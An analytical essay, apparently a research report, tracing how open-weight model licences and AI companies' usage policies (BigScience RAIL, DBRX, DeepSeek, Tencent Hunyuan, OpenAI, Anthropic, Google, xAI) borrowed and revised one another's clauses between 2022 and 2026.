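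It also reached the policy for DBRX, a language model that Databricks released in March 2024. Halfacree, in *Databricks Releases DBRX, a State-of-the-Art Generative AI LLM*, quotes two of the policy's restrictions, and both match BigCode's version rather than BLOOM's. The labelling clause covers only a "public context", and the medical clause covers only advice "intended to be a substitute for professional medical advice, diagnosis, or treatment". The labelling clause also repeats a small inconsistency in BigCode's, which cut "and/or content" from the first half of the sentence but left it in the second.

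In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that BigScience member yjernite opened on Hugging Face, a researcher in linguistic steganography objected to the labelling rule. Linguistic steganography hides a secret message in ordinary-looking text so that a censor doesn't suspect it is there. Language models can produce such text, but a label would draw attention to it. The researcher warned that the clause would threaten the field's existence if it came into wide use. BigScience replied that it would consider the comment and share it with other members. Limiting the rule to public contexts, as BigCode did, would hardly help, because people evading censorship may need to hide their messages in public posts.

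The licence that Databricks (2024) wrote for DBRX combines text from two families. It includes the right to restrict use "(remotely or otherwise)", a phrase that appears in every licence in the table, although remote restriction is an odd power to include in licences for downloadable weights. It also includes BLOOM's duty to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. The paragraphs on termination and governing law match Meta's Llama 2 licence almost word for word, with the names changed. DBRX also has Llama 2's rule that companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for a separate licence.

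### DeepSeek's text beside its source

DeepSeek (2023) began its model licence with a preamble explaining why it wrote the licence, which includes the phrase "we took inspiration from open source permissive licenses". That phrase had already appeared in BigScience's general licence and in Stable Diffusion's. Another sentence in the preamble comes from BLOOM's licence, where it read "BigScience believes in the intersection between open and responsible AI development". The Stable Diffusion licence changed the subject to "We", and DeepSeek kept that change. DeepSeek's licence defines "we" as its companies in Beijing and Hangzhou, so it formally attributes to DeepSeek a belief that BigScience had stated as its own.

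DeepSeek's immediate source was most likely a revised Stable Diffusion licence of 24 November 2022. The August version allowed the licensor to update the model remotely and required users to try to use the latest version. The November text, listed in the public catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB as *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License* (2022), lacks both provisions, and DeepSeek's paragraph ends where the November one does.

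DeepSeek adapted this text carefully in some places and hastily in others. It changed "Multimodal generative models" to "Large generative models" and removed the references to artists. It also added letters to a list of conditions that another sentence cites as "4.a", which the Stable Diffusion text had left unlettered. But the trademark clause has "DeepSeek' trademarks", apparently because someone replaced the word in "Licensors' trademarks" and left the apostrophe.

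DeepSeek kept seven of the 11 restrictions in the Stable Diffusion licence word for word. The seven cover minors, false information, harassment, automated decisions, vulnerable groups and the two forms of discrimination. As a result, a Chinese company's licence contains language from the EU's draft rules on social scoring. The wording on vulnerable groups is evidence that DeepSeek copied a RAIL licence rather than the draft law itself. BigScience had changed the draft's "physical or mental disability" to "social, physical or mental characteristics", and DeepSeek's licence has BigScience's version.

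DeepSeek rewrote two clauses. It removed the American-sounding "federal, state, local" from the ban on breaking the law and added a ban on infringing others' "lawful rights and interests", a stock phrase in English translations of Chinese statutes. The clause on personal information previously covered only information that could be used to harm someone. DeepSeek's version covers any personal information spread without authorisation or for unreasonable use.

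DeepSeek's licence dropped the clauses on medical advice and on justice, policing and asylum. It gives no reason, but the clauses could have discouraged hospitals and public authorities from using the model. It also added two bans, one on military use "in any way" and one on "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements". The second is vague but easily explained by China's measures on generative AI, which had taken effect two months earlier.

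Another new paragraph uses the vocabulary of China's data protection statute, making the user an "independent personal information processor" who is responsible for complying with the law. The paragraph on governing law names Chinese law and the courts of Hangzhou, but otherwise closely follows the one in Meta's Llama 2 licence, which was three months old at the time. It even excludes the same UN convention on the sale of goods.

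DeepSeek therefore chose parts from at least two licences and adapted them to Chinese law. The changes show that somebody thought about the text, and the additions suggest coercive pressure from the Chinese state, but neither shows why DeepSeek kept the rest. Tencent later reused some of the same clauses.

### When a licence makes copying compulsory

DeepSeek could have written its own list of restrictions, but anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version of BLOOM or Stable Diffusion must pass on the original ones. Under paragraph 4 of those licences, anyone who redistributes the model or a derivative must include the restrictions as an enforceable term in their agreement with recipients, notify later users of them, and provide a copy of the licence. Under paragraph 5, they must also require all their own users to comply. DeepSeek copied these pass-through terms too.

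The definition of a derivative covers modified versions of the model and models made by distillation, where a developer trains a second model on the outputs of the first to make it perform similarly. Even if the second model shares none of the original weights, its developer still has to attach the list.

BigCode's licence loosened this rule by letting developers who share a modified version write their own restrictions instead of copying the exact wording, provided that the new restrictions are similar and accomplish the same purpose.

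It isn't clear who could enforce the restrictions after another company modifies a model. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a person online. It leaves open whether the victim could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether BigScience could sue the company that improved the model for doing nothing. BigScience left enforcement to the discretion of whoever adopts the licence, and argued that the constant possibility of enforcement deters misuse even when nobody is actively enforcing the restrictions.

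At least one large company, SK Telecom, has written guidance on the duty. Its *BigScience RAIL Guide* says that derivative models must apply the same restrictions and refers developers to the company's open-source office when they build a service on a language model.

Many other developers probably ignore it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 320,065 links between parent models and their derivatives on Hugging Face, and found that 15% of derivatives had a different licence from the parent. They put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the direction of these changes. Both Stable Diffusion licences came near the start, which means derivatives tended to move away from them. MIT and Apache 2.0, which contain no use restrictions, came later. But BLOOM's licence fell between MIT and Apache 2.0, and a generic "openrail"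 label was near the end.

The restrictions seem to disappear almost completely when developers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, linked popular models to about 136,000 software repositories that used them. Of the repositories that used models with a machine-learning licence, a category that includes RAIL, only 0.4% had a licence of that kind themselves. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) puts the figure at 4.2%.

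These numbers don't measure breaches directly. A repository may contain only code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, so its owner isn't redistributing the weights. The owner may also license the code under MIT and put the model's restrictions in separate terms for users, but it is unlikely that more than 90% of them did this. The duty to copy the list evidently works better between models, where keeping the parent's licence only requires leaving a label unchanged, than between a model and an application.

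### Why developers wanted a ready-made list

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of these licences, written partly by people who had helped to create them. It collected 77 clauses from seven licences, including those of BigScience, BigCode, Llama 2 and Falcon, and sorted them into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, while fewer had clauses on health care or military use. BigCode's list derives from BigScience's, so the overlap does not reflect seven independent choices.

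The researchers also interviewed four developers who had released projects under responsible AI licences. One, a researcher and entrepreneur, said licensing was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't ...". Another avoided modifying an existing open-source licence because users would struggle to tell variants apart. A roboticist needed terms about physical destruction that other licences lacked.

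These four interviews are better evidence of motive than matching text, but the sample is very small and only one developer explicitly mentioned lacking expertise. That developer's explanation fits wanting to save legal costs better than wanting to look respectable. The developers also said they were worried about misuse and wanted to release their work openly, so a copied list could still reflect a sincere aim.

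McDuff and colleagues responded to the demand with a licence generator. The user chooses what to license and whether to allow commercial use, then receives 10 mandatory clauses and can add any of 15 optional ones. In a follow-up paper, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 308 licences created with the generator between March 2024 and May 2025, leaving out obvious tests. AMD used it to license language models, and Roblox used it for a model of 3D objects. Research-only licences were the most popular type, and nearly half of the licences covered source code.

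About half the users customised their clauses. The rest presumably accepted the ten mandatory clauses, much as earlier developers had accepted BigScience's list. The paper describes its results as convergence on common sets of clauses, but the generator guaranteed much of that convergence by requiring those ten. The optional choices are more informative: users often added clauses on deception and malware, but seldom added those on warfare or bodily harm.

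The follow-up also measured how much wording existing licences share by counting pairs of consecutive words. Some licences were almost identical, and most had at least 10% overlap with another. Low overlap is weak evidence of copying, since legal documents on similar subjects will share pairs such as "of individuals" anyway.

The paper's example shows the difference between a shared topic and text reuse. BigScience's clause forbids users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Llama's policy lists "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying", and Gemma's covers methods of harassment or bullying used to "intimidate, abuse, or insult others". All three prohibit much the same behaviour, but the BigScience clause shares no word pair with either of the others, and the Llama and Gemma clauses share only "of individuals", "individuals or" and "or bullying". DeepSeek's harassment clause,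 however, is identical to BigScience's.

### A smaller share but a larger number

RAIL licences spread quickly on Hugging Face, but their share of licensed models later fell. The percentages below exclude models without a licence.

| Date | Licences counted | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | RAIL | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | RAIL | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | RAIL | 41,700 | 24.0% |
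| January 2024 | RAIL and Llama 2 | 45,266 | 26.0% |
| 2025 | RAIL, as the follow-up defines it | About 78,000 | 12.1% |
| April 2025 | Machine-learning licences, in Jewitt and colleagues | 114,797 | 19.0% |

Between January 2024 and 2025, the number of models with responsible AI licence clauses nearly doubled in the two McDuff studies, but their share of all licensed models halved because the total grew from about 174,000 to almost 650,000.

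But the two studies may not have counted the same thing. In 2024 McDuff and colleagues counted Llama 2 separately from RAIL. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues did not distinguish RAIL from other licences with use restrictions, and named Llama and Gemma among their examples. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) again puts Llama and Gemma in a separate category. If the 2025 figure includes Llama and Gemma, it is fairer to compare it with 26.0% in 2024, which makes the fall slightly steeper.

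But a broad definition is hard to reconcile with the 19.0% that Jewitt and colleagues found at about the same time. The follow-up may have counted only models with a RAIL label despite its broader definition, or Jewitt and colleagues may have included licences that the follow-up left out. The number of models rose and their share fell on any of these readings, though the share may have fallen from 26% to 19% instead of from 24% to 12%.

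The rise and the fall are both poor measures of how many developers believed in the restrictions. In 2024 text-to-image models were the most common type under these licences, largely because of Stable Diffusion. Many people who published fine-tuned versions of it had no choice of licence, as with Llama 2. When developers moved to models under Apache 2.0 or MIT, RAIL's share could fall without anyone rejecting the restrictions. In January 2024 RAIL ranked second by number of models but fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

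### Developers who dropped the restrictions

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, dropping the borrowed clauses and its own ban on military use 15 months after introducing them. It had trained R1 from the base version of its V3 model, which was under the older licence. Any other developer who trained a model from V3 would have had to pass the restrictions on, but DeepSeek owned V3 and could license R1 however it liked.

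The Allen Institute for AI also switched licences for Dolma, a training dataset, from one with use restrictions to an open data licence. This enabled it to release the OLMo models under Apache 2.0. According to McDuff and colleagues, Stable Diffusion moved from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source licence and then back to a RAIL licence. They attribute such changes partly to uncertainty, since nobody has standardised the clauses or tested them in court.

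Professional norms may also have worked against the restrictions. Many open-source developers believe people should be free to run software for any purpose, and a RAIL licence conflicts with that principle. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits do more to encourage openness than the threat of legal enforcement does to encourage compliance. A company that wants developers to build on its model therefore has a reason to drop its restrictions, even if it still dislikes the uses they banned.

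DeepSeek's change suggests that it was not strongly committed to the licence clauses. It could have kept them without reviewers or monitoring, by attaching them to the new model as before, but it dropped them when it released its most prominent model. It may never have cared much about them, or it may have concluded that they put off legitimate users without stopping anyone else. It kept restrictions in the terms for its chatbot, where it can close the accounts of people who break them.

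## Tencent's Hunyuan policy and where its clauses came from

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, has released many of its Hunyuan models with open weights. For much of 2024 and 2025, their licence included a usage policy, which grew to 20 items. DeepSeek had mostly adapted one list of restrictions, but Tencent combined at least three: a responsible AI licence, OpenAI's usage policy and Meta's policy for Llama.

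Tencent last modified the policy on 5 November 2024, the day it released the language model Hunyuan-Large, according to ApX's *Hunyuan Large*. Some items may be older, since the Hugging Face page for Tencent's *HunyuanDiT*, an image model, already listed a Hunyuan community licence in mid-2024. Tencent's September 2025 licence for the image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 still contains the November 2024 policy (Tencent, 2025).

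### Tracing the 20 items

OpenAI has since rewritten its policy, but other companies' copies preserve the 2024 wording. Lunar AI (2024) published nearly all of it under its own name, keeping OpenAI's effective date and a stray reference to "your GPT". WiredWhite reproduced the four universal rules and left OpenAI's name in. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) confirms a revision on 10 January 2024. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes the same division into universal rules and rules for people building on OpenAI's products.

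In the table below, high certainty means that the two texts share distinctive wording or, for item 5, a distinctive order.

| Item | Likely source | Tencent's change | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use outside the permitted territory | Tencent | New | Medium |
| 2. Breaking the law | BigCode | Added "or any other" law | High |
| 3. Harming "Yourself or others" | OpenAI | Removed the examples | High |
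| 4. Repurposing output to cause harm | OpenAI | Added harm to "Yourself" | High |
| 5. Circumventing safeguards | OpenAI | Removed the exceptions | High |
| 6. Exploiting minors | BigCode | None | High |
| 7. Harmful false information | BigCode | Added "or influencing elections" | High |
| 8. Fake reviews and engagement | Meta | None | High |
| 9. Harassment | BigCode | None | High |
| 10. Malware | BigCode | Almost none | High |
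| 11. Personal information | BigCode | None | High |
| 12. Unlabelled machine output | BigCode | Corrected "disclaiming" | High |
| 13. Impersonation | Meta | None | High |
| 14. High-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI | Added "medicine/health" | High |
| 15. Disrespecting other countries' morals | Tencent | New | Medium |
| 16. Extremism and terrorism | Unclear | Unclear | Low |
| 17. Discrimination | BigCode | Merged two clauses | High |
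| 18. Exploiting vulnerable groups | BigCode | None | High |
| 19. Military purposes | Unclear | Unclear | Low |
| 20. Unlicensed professional practice | Meta | "Related" became "other" | High |

Nine items come from the RAIL family, and several details suggest BigCode's version. Tencent's policy prohibits harassment only if it is intentional, and spreading personal information only if the purpose is to harm. The labelling clause also repeats BigCode's inconsistent use of "and/or content". But Tencent may not have taken the text directly from BigCode, since Halfacree quotes the same labelling clause from Databricks' policy for DBRX.

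Tencent corrected the mistake its predecessors had copied in that clause, replacing "intelligibly disclaiming" with "conspicuously identifying". Item 7's addition on elections also matters, because a false story about a candidate's policies may influence voters without clearly harming anyone. But the item covers only verifiably false information, whereas OpenAI's 2024 rules for developers banned political campaigning altogether.

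The best evidence for OpenAI's influence is the order of items 2 to 5 in Tencent's policy, which matches the order of OpenAI's four universal rules. Those rules were to comply with the law, not to harm yourself or others, not to repurpose output to harm others, and to respect safeguards. Tencent covered the same subjects but used BigCode's wording for the first.

Item 14 is even closer to OpenAI's policy. OpenAI gave 11 examples of areas where it banned high-stakes automated decisions, starting with law enforcement and migration. Tencent kept all 11 in order and inserted "medicine/health" after migration. OpenAI's list now includes medical decisions too.

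Tencent's version of the safeguards rule is stricter than OpenAI's. OpenAI allowed people to circumvent safeguards if they had its support, as members of its network of outside testers might, or if they were doing research under its publication policy. Tencent makes neither exception, so a researcher who tests whether a Hunyuan model's refusals are easy to bypass appears to breach the licence.

Three items and the opening sentence of Tencent's Hunyuan policy come from Meta's policy for Llama. Both companies begin by promising to promote "safe and fair use" of their "tools and features". OpenAI also restricted impersonation, but Tencent used Meta's phrase "without consent, authorization, or legal right", and OpenAI's wording did not include "authorization".

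Tencent seems to have compared the lists from BigCode, Meta and OpenAI before combining them. It used ten of the 14 restrictions in BigCode's licence, merging two into one item. The other four cover impersonation, automated legal decisions, medical advice, and justice, policing and asylum, and for these subjects Tencent used text from Meta or OpenAI. Pasting the three lists together would probably have produced two clauses on impersonation and two on automated decisions.

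### The excluded countries and the morality clause

The licence does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Tencent wrote the same exclusion into the licences for its video model, HunyuanVideo (2024), and for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 (2025). Tencent gives no reason for the exclusion. It may have excluded these places because all three have strict data protection laws, and the EU had also just passed its AI Act.

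Meta excluded European developers before Tencent did. In September 2024 it withheld the rights to its multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which process images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the EU. Tencent's exclusion is much broader. The HunyuanImage 3.0 licence forbids people to display the model's output outside the permitted territory, so someone in Brazil could make a picture legally and breach the licence by showing it in France. Yet Tencent also states in the licence that it "claims no rights in Outputs You generate".

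This confused users. In *Hunyuan License?*, a forum post about HunyuanVideo, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could make videos with the model, publish them on YouTube or use them commercially. Arunderan had also heard a rumour that a well-known AI video maker had taken down a Hunyuan video because of the licence.

The territorial exclusion is listed first among the policy's use restrictions, but it mainly limits Tencent's legal exposure and does little to address misuse. It bars all use in Spain, even by a hospital, while a fraudster in Canada may download the model as long as they don't use it for fraud.

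Item 15 forbids any use that violates or disrespects the "social ethics and moral standards" of other places. China's 2023 measures on generative AI contain a similar duty to respect social morality and ethics, which may be the source. Tencent applied the duty to other countries' standards, perhaps because it was writing for foreign users. The clause is nearly impossible to apply literally because the policy doesn't specify whose standards count. A picture of two men kissing, for example, is unremarkable in some countries and offends official morals in others.

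### Commercial terms from Llama and DBRX

The Hunyuan licence also borrows heavily from earlier licences. Meta set the pattern with Llama 2 in July 2023, and Databricks followed it closely for DBRX. Gradient Flow compared those two licences point by point and found only two differences in their restrictions: Databricks required people to mark modified files and to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

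| Term | Llama 2, 2023 | DBRX, 2024 | HunyuanImage 3.0, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users above which a company needs a separate licence | 700 million | 700 million | 100 million |
| Whether affiliates' users count | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Models that users may not improve | Other large language models | Other large language models | Any other AI model |
| Notice file with each copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
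| Marking modified files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to use the latest version | No | Yes | No |
| Territory | Worldwide | Worldwide | Excludes the EU, UK and South Korea |
| Governing law | California | California | Hong Kong |

The user threshold is a commercial term, not a safety measure. A threshold of 700 million monthly users affects only a handful of the world's largest technology companies, which are the most likely to compete with the developer. Tencent's lower threshold affects many more companies. All three licences count users in the month before the model's release, so a startup that passes the threshold later doesn't need a new licence for that version. Tencent also left out the reference to affiliates, so a literal reading of its licence could let a small subsidiary of a very large company use the model without asking.

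Tencent widened the ban on improving other language models to cover all other AI models, presumably because Hunyuan includes image, video and 3D models. Meta, which wrote the original ban, had already dropped it by then. From Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta let developers use Llama's output to train other models if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. One Hugging Face user objected in *License...?* that there was little point in Tencent competing with Alibaba's Qwen-Image, which was completely open, if nobody could use Hunyuan to improve other models.

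The ban also conflicts with the licence's definition of a derivative. Tencent exempts Hunyuan and its derivatives from the ban, and derivatives include any model trained on Hunyuan's output to perform similarly. A developer who distils Hunyuan into a new model could argue that the new model is an exempt derivative. The conflict arises because Tencent combined two approaches. BigScience defined derivatives broadly to extend its restrictions to distilled models, whereas Meta wanted to stop people from making such models.

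Tencent probably took its definition directly from the terms for Google's Gemma models, published in February 2024, which have nearly the same wording. Tencent's pass-through clause, which requires anyone who distributes the model to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision in any agreement", is also very close to Google's. A RAIL licence in Tencent's cloud documentation has an older form of this clause, but that is not evidence of who drafted the Hunyuan licence.

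The notice file seems to combine two of these sources. The instruction to include it, with an exception for hosted services, follows Google's wording. The text of the notice follows Meta's formula that the model "is licensed under" a named community licence, with all rights reserved. Tencent added a request that users publish at least one blog post or public statement about their experience with the model.

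One sentence in Tencent's licence may contain a copying error. Databricks's licence exempts a company that receives DBRX inside a finished product from Section 3, which contains the user threshold. Tencent's licence has almost the same sentence with the same section number, but its Section 3 covers distribution and its threshold is in Section 4. Tencent may have intended this, since the sentence appears in Section 3 and makes sense there. If it didn't, the mistake means that a company with 200 million users needs Tencent's permission even to use another company's product with Hunyuan built in.

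### How carefully Tencent chose the clauses

The shared wording shows that Tencent's drafters worked from these texts or close copies, but not why they kept each clause.

On the more favourable reading, Tencent's drafters read widely and took the best available version of each rule. They could respectably have attached a standardised list, as Klyman notes open-weight developers increasingly do. Instead, they replaced four of BigCode's clauses, corrected an error that at least three earlier drafters had missed, and added rules on elections and health care. They spent time on these changes even though most users would never notice them.

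On the less favourable reading, the drafters wanted a policy that covered everything its competitors' policies covered, and gave little thought to how anyone would apply it. Item 3 forbids harming "Yourself or others" without OpenAI's explanatory examples, and covers much of what the later items forbid. The policy also didn't change with the product. No item mentions sexual images of real adults made without their consent, an obvious risk with an image generator, although the bans on harm and impersonation would cover many cases. The HunyuanImage 3.0 licence even defines the model as "Tencent Hunyuan Image 2.1", apparently left over from the previous release.

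The corrections and the lack of duplicates make it unlikely that Tencent simply pasted the clauses in. But a good lawyer could have done this editing without knowing how people misuse image generators. The clauses that Tencent wrote or tightened mostly concern where people may use the model, how large a licensee may be and what people may train with it. Those clauses show more attention to Tencent's legal and commercial position than to preventing harm.

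### Tencent's newest model has no such policy

Tencent no longer attaches the policy to its flagship model. In July 2026 it released Hy3, a language model with 295 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, which has no user threshold or excluded countries (Tencent, 2026). The licence section of the Hy3 model card doesn't mention a separate usage policy. The April preview still had geographical limits, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. In a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, users in the EU thanked Tencent for removing the limits.

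In its announcement, Tencent calls the new licence "commercially friendly" and stresses that developers worldwide can use the model, but doesn't explain what happened to the 20 restrictions. Like DeepSeek, Tencent gave up its list when it wanted more developers to adopt its model. The change applies only to Hy3, so users of earlier models such as HunyuanImage 3.0 still need to check the licences that came with them. Tencent Cloud customers also have to follow its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which Tencent updated eight days after releasing Hy3.

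## The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

OpenAI has revised its usage policy three times since the January 2024 version that Tencent drew on, and Anthropic revises its policy about once a year. Dated versions of both show at least roughly which company changed a rule first. The order is harder to establish for Google and xAI, where the best evidence is a comparison of five companies' terms as they stood in November 2025.

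### Revisions from 2022 to 2026

Until October 2022, developers who built on OpenAI's models had to submit their applications and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the wait that month, and on 9 November it stopped requiring developers to register applications. It planned to look for violations with automated and manual checks instead. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT. No company could approve each use of a public chatbot in advance, so OpenAI had to rely on general rules and catching people who broke them.

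| In force | Company | Main contents or changes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI | Merged its policies on use cases and content; added guidance on high-risk industries |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Banned campaigning and automated decisions on credit, jobs and housing; required professional review of some advice |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Separated universal rules from rules for particular services |
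| 2024 | Anthropic | Renamed the policy; set out high-risk uses with extra requirements |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Clarified prohibitions under applicable laws |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Added detail on agents and hacking; narrowed its restrictions on politics |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Returned to one set of rules for all products |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Added sections on deceptive campaigns and physical actions; loosened its election rules |
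| November 2026 | OpenAI | Extended its high-stakes rule to actions; added sections on training models and reselling access |

Anthropic's policy has kept roughly the same order since 2023, starting with bans, then conditions for sensitive uses, then a duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. But it has grown longer. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had 34 bulleted prohibitions, seven of which applied only to businesses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) has 88 and is about two and a half times as long as OpenAI's.

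The number of bullets exaggerates how much more Anthropic now forbids. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the new section on deceptive campaigns gathers rules previously scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Fake personas still appear in two places. Other clauses cover newer tactics. One, reported in Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026), forbids setting up supposedly independent websites so that search engines and AI systems repeat their claims.

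OpenAI's changelog dates its single set of rules to 29 October 2025, but a copy of OpenAI's page saved on 3 October already has the same wording on elections and high-stakes decisions. A gap of a few weeks between two companies' official dates is therefore weak evidence of which company wrote a rule first.

### Elections

In September 2023 Anthropic banned businesses from creating targeted campaigns to influence elections and from political advocacy and lobbying. OpenAI had a ban on campaigning by January 2024. Elections were due that year in the United States, India and the EU, so both companies had the same reason to be cautious, and either could have adopted its ban without copying the other.

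Since then their rules have moved apart. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* describes how the September 2025 revision replaced blanket prohibitions on political content with narrower ones on deception and disruption. A blanket ban on personalised vote targeting remained until November 2026, when, as Rijo reported, Anthropic dropped that as well. OpenAI kept its wording. Both the copy that OpenAI's customers could read in November 2025 and the policy now in force ban "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". (Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting.)

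A candidate's staff can now use Claude to write a different letter for each group of voters, as long as the letters are truthful and don't hide who sent them. On its face, OpenAI's policy prohibits this even when the letters meet those conditions.

The American midterm elections, though an obvious common event, don't explain the timing well. Anthropic announced its looser rules on 8 October 2026 and brought them into force on 12 November, nine days after the vote. A company responding to an election would normally want its new rules in place beforehand. Anthropic may have waited to avoid changing the rules during the campaign, or the date may reflect its annual schedule.

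Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) suggests that few people were breaking the older, stricter rules. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, requests that violated the election policies made up about 0.002%, which would be about five conversations. This low rate could make a broad ban look unnecessary, but it could also mean that campaigns obeyed the ban and went elsewhere.

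### Professional advice and high-stakes decisions

OpenAI added guidance on high-risk industries in February 2023. Seven months later, Anthropic's policy required a qualified professional to review any legal, medical or financial advice that a business gave consumers with Claude's help. OpenAI's guidance probably already covered such advice, in which case OpenAI addressed it before Anthropic did.

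OpenAI and Anthropic revised their rules on advice again in 2025, about two months apart. The law firm Baker Donelson points out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that OpenAI's new rule mirrors the revision Anthropic announced in August. The firm also connects both revisions to laws in California and other states that require licensed professionals to oversee AI in health care. One of these, California's Assembly Bill 3030, took effect on 1 January 2025.

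The state laws can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic required professional review, since both already did by January 2024, but they may explain a change of wording. OpenAI's 2024 policy required a "qualified" professional, and its current one requires a "licensed" professional. Anthropic still uses "qualified" but adds that the professional must be licensed where the law requires it.

In most American states, anyone may prepare tax returns for pay without a licence. A startup that used Claude to prepare a customer's return would still need a qualified person to check it, because Anthropic's policy names tax returns. OpenAI's rule on advice probably wouldn't apply, because it covers only advice that requires a licence.

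Rules on high-stakes decisions have a similar history. Anthropic's 2023 policy banned automated decisions about credit, employment and housing, and OpenAI's January 2024 policy listed 11 areas for such decisions. In 2024 Anthropic moved towards setting conditions. Its *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* describes a separate group of high-risk uses with additional requirements. By October 2025 OpenAI's policy listed 13 areas and required human review in all of them.

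OpenAI's additions seem to draw more on statutes than on Anthropic's policy. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination covers decisions about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. OpenAI's newer list includes all eight and uses the same phrase, "essential government services", whereas its January 2024 list included neither legal nor medical decisions. Most of the remaining areas, such as migration and product safety components, come from the EU AI Act.

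The Act also explains the timing of another OpenAI revision, which clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the Act's first bans began to apply. OpenAI's policy now forbids several practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and inferring emotions in workplaces and schools. Anthropic's clause on sorting people by biometric data lists the same sensitive traits as the Act, from trade union membership to sexual orientation. Anthropic goes further than the Act in places. For example, it bans systems that infer emotions in any setting, except for medical or safety reasons.

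In November 2026 Anthropic defined 11 high-risk areas in detail. As Rijo reported, it also removed journalism from its list, and OpenAI's list didn't include journalism either. Nine of OpenAI's 12 current headings have a close counterpart in Anthropic's list. This is one of the few places where the two policies have clearly become more alike.

Anthropic also added an exception that OpenAI doesn't have. Where the law permits, Claude may approve some requests without human review if the decision is wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or authorising care that a clinician has ordered. A refusal or a reduced payment still needs a qualified reviewer. The exception is commercially useful to Anthropic, which launched a health care product in January 2026 and promoted it for reviewing such authorisations. It is also fairly sensible, because mistakes are most likely to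 harm people who are refused or paid less.

### Hacking and AI agents

Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with hacking in a few general lines. The 2025 revision added detail after the company published a report on how criminals used Claude for malware and cyberattacks. Its current policy has eight specific bans, including one on remote access tools that hide below the operating system. It exempts security testing that the system's owner has authorised, and researchers can apply for looser safeguards.

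OpenAI covers the same subject in one item, which bans "malicious or abusive cyber activity" along with damage to other people's systems and property. The other companies don't seem to have followed Anthropic, which wrote its long rules after misuse of its own product, and misuse at one company gives the others less reason to change their rules.

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as browsing the web or sending emails. Anthropic addressed them first, publishing examples of prohibited agentic use alongside its September 2025 revision. About 14 months later, OpenAI changed one word in its policy, which had required human review of high-stakes "decisions" and now requires it for high-stakes "actions", a term that includes transactions and submissions. The new wording covers an agent that files someone's visa application, which could affect their right to stay in a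 country even though the agent hasn't decided anything. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls this change a clarification, but the new wording covers more than the old.

Imitation is a weak explanation for a gap of 14 months. Both companies were selling agents that could do more each year, and Anthropic cites Claude's longer and more independent work as a reason for its 2026 changes. Anthropic also added rules for machines that Claude controls without human approval, such as vehicles, industrial presses and medical devices. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time, and limits on things like speed and force must not depend on the model's output. OpenAI's policy has no comparable section.

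OpenAI and Anthropic announced their 2026 revisions 13 days apart, but apart from high-stakes uses, the changes have little in common. OpenAI's were mostly about training rival models, young users, resellers and national security, while Anthropic's were mostly about deceptive campaigns, elections and physical machines. Each company seems to have been dealing with its own problems rather than reacting to the other.

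### Five companies' terms in November 2025

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* compares the terms of these four companies and DeepSeek across 15 categories. Davidson and colleagues checked the other companies' terms against Anthropic's clause by clause and added whatever Anthropic's didn't have. They found Google's the hardest to compare because its rules were spread over a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI and several sets of terms for developers.

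| Companies | Categories |
|---|---|
| All five | Illegal activity; violence and hate; child safety; abuse of the platform |
| All but one | Privacy (not Google); bullying, self-harm and similar content (not xAI); fraud (not DeepSeek); high-stakes uses (not DeepSeek) |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Misinformation; elections |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek | Attacks on computer systems |
| Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek | Sexually explicit content |
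| Anthropic and OpenAI | Weapons; surveillance and criminal justice |
| Anthropic only | Critical infrastructure |

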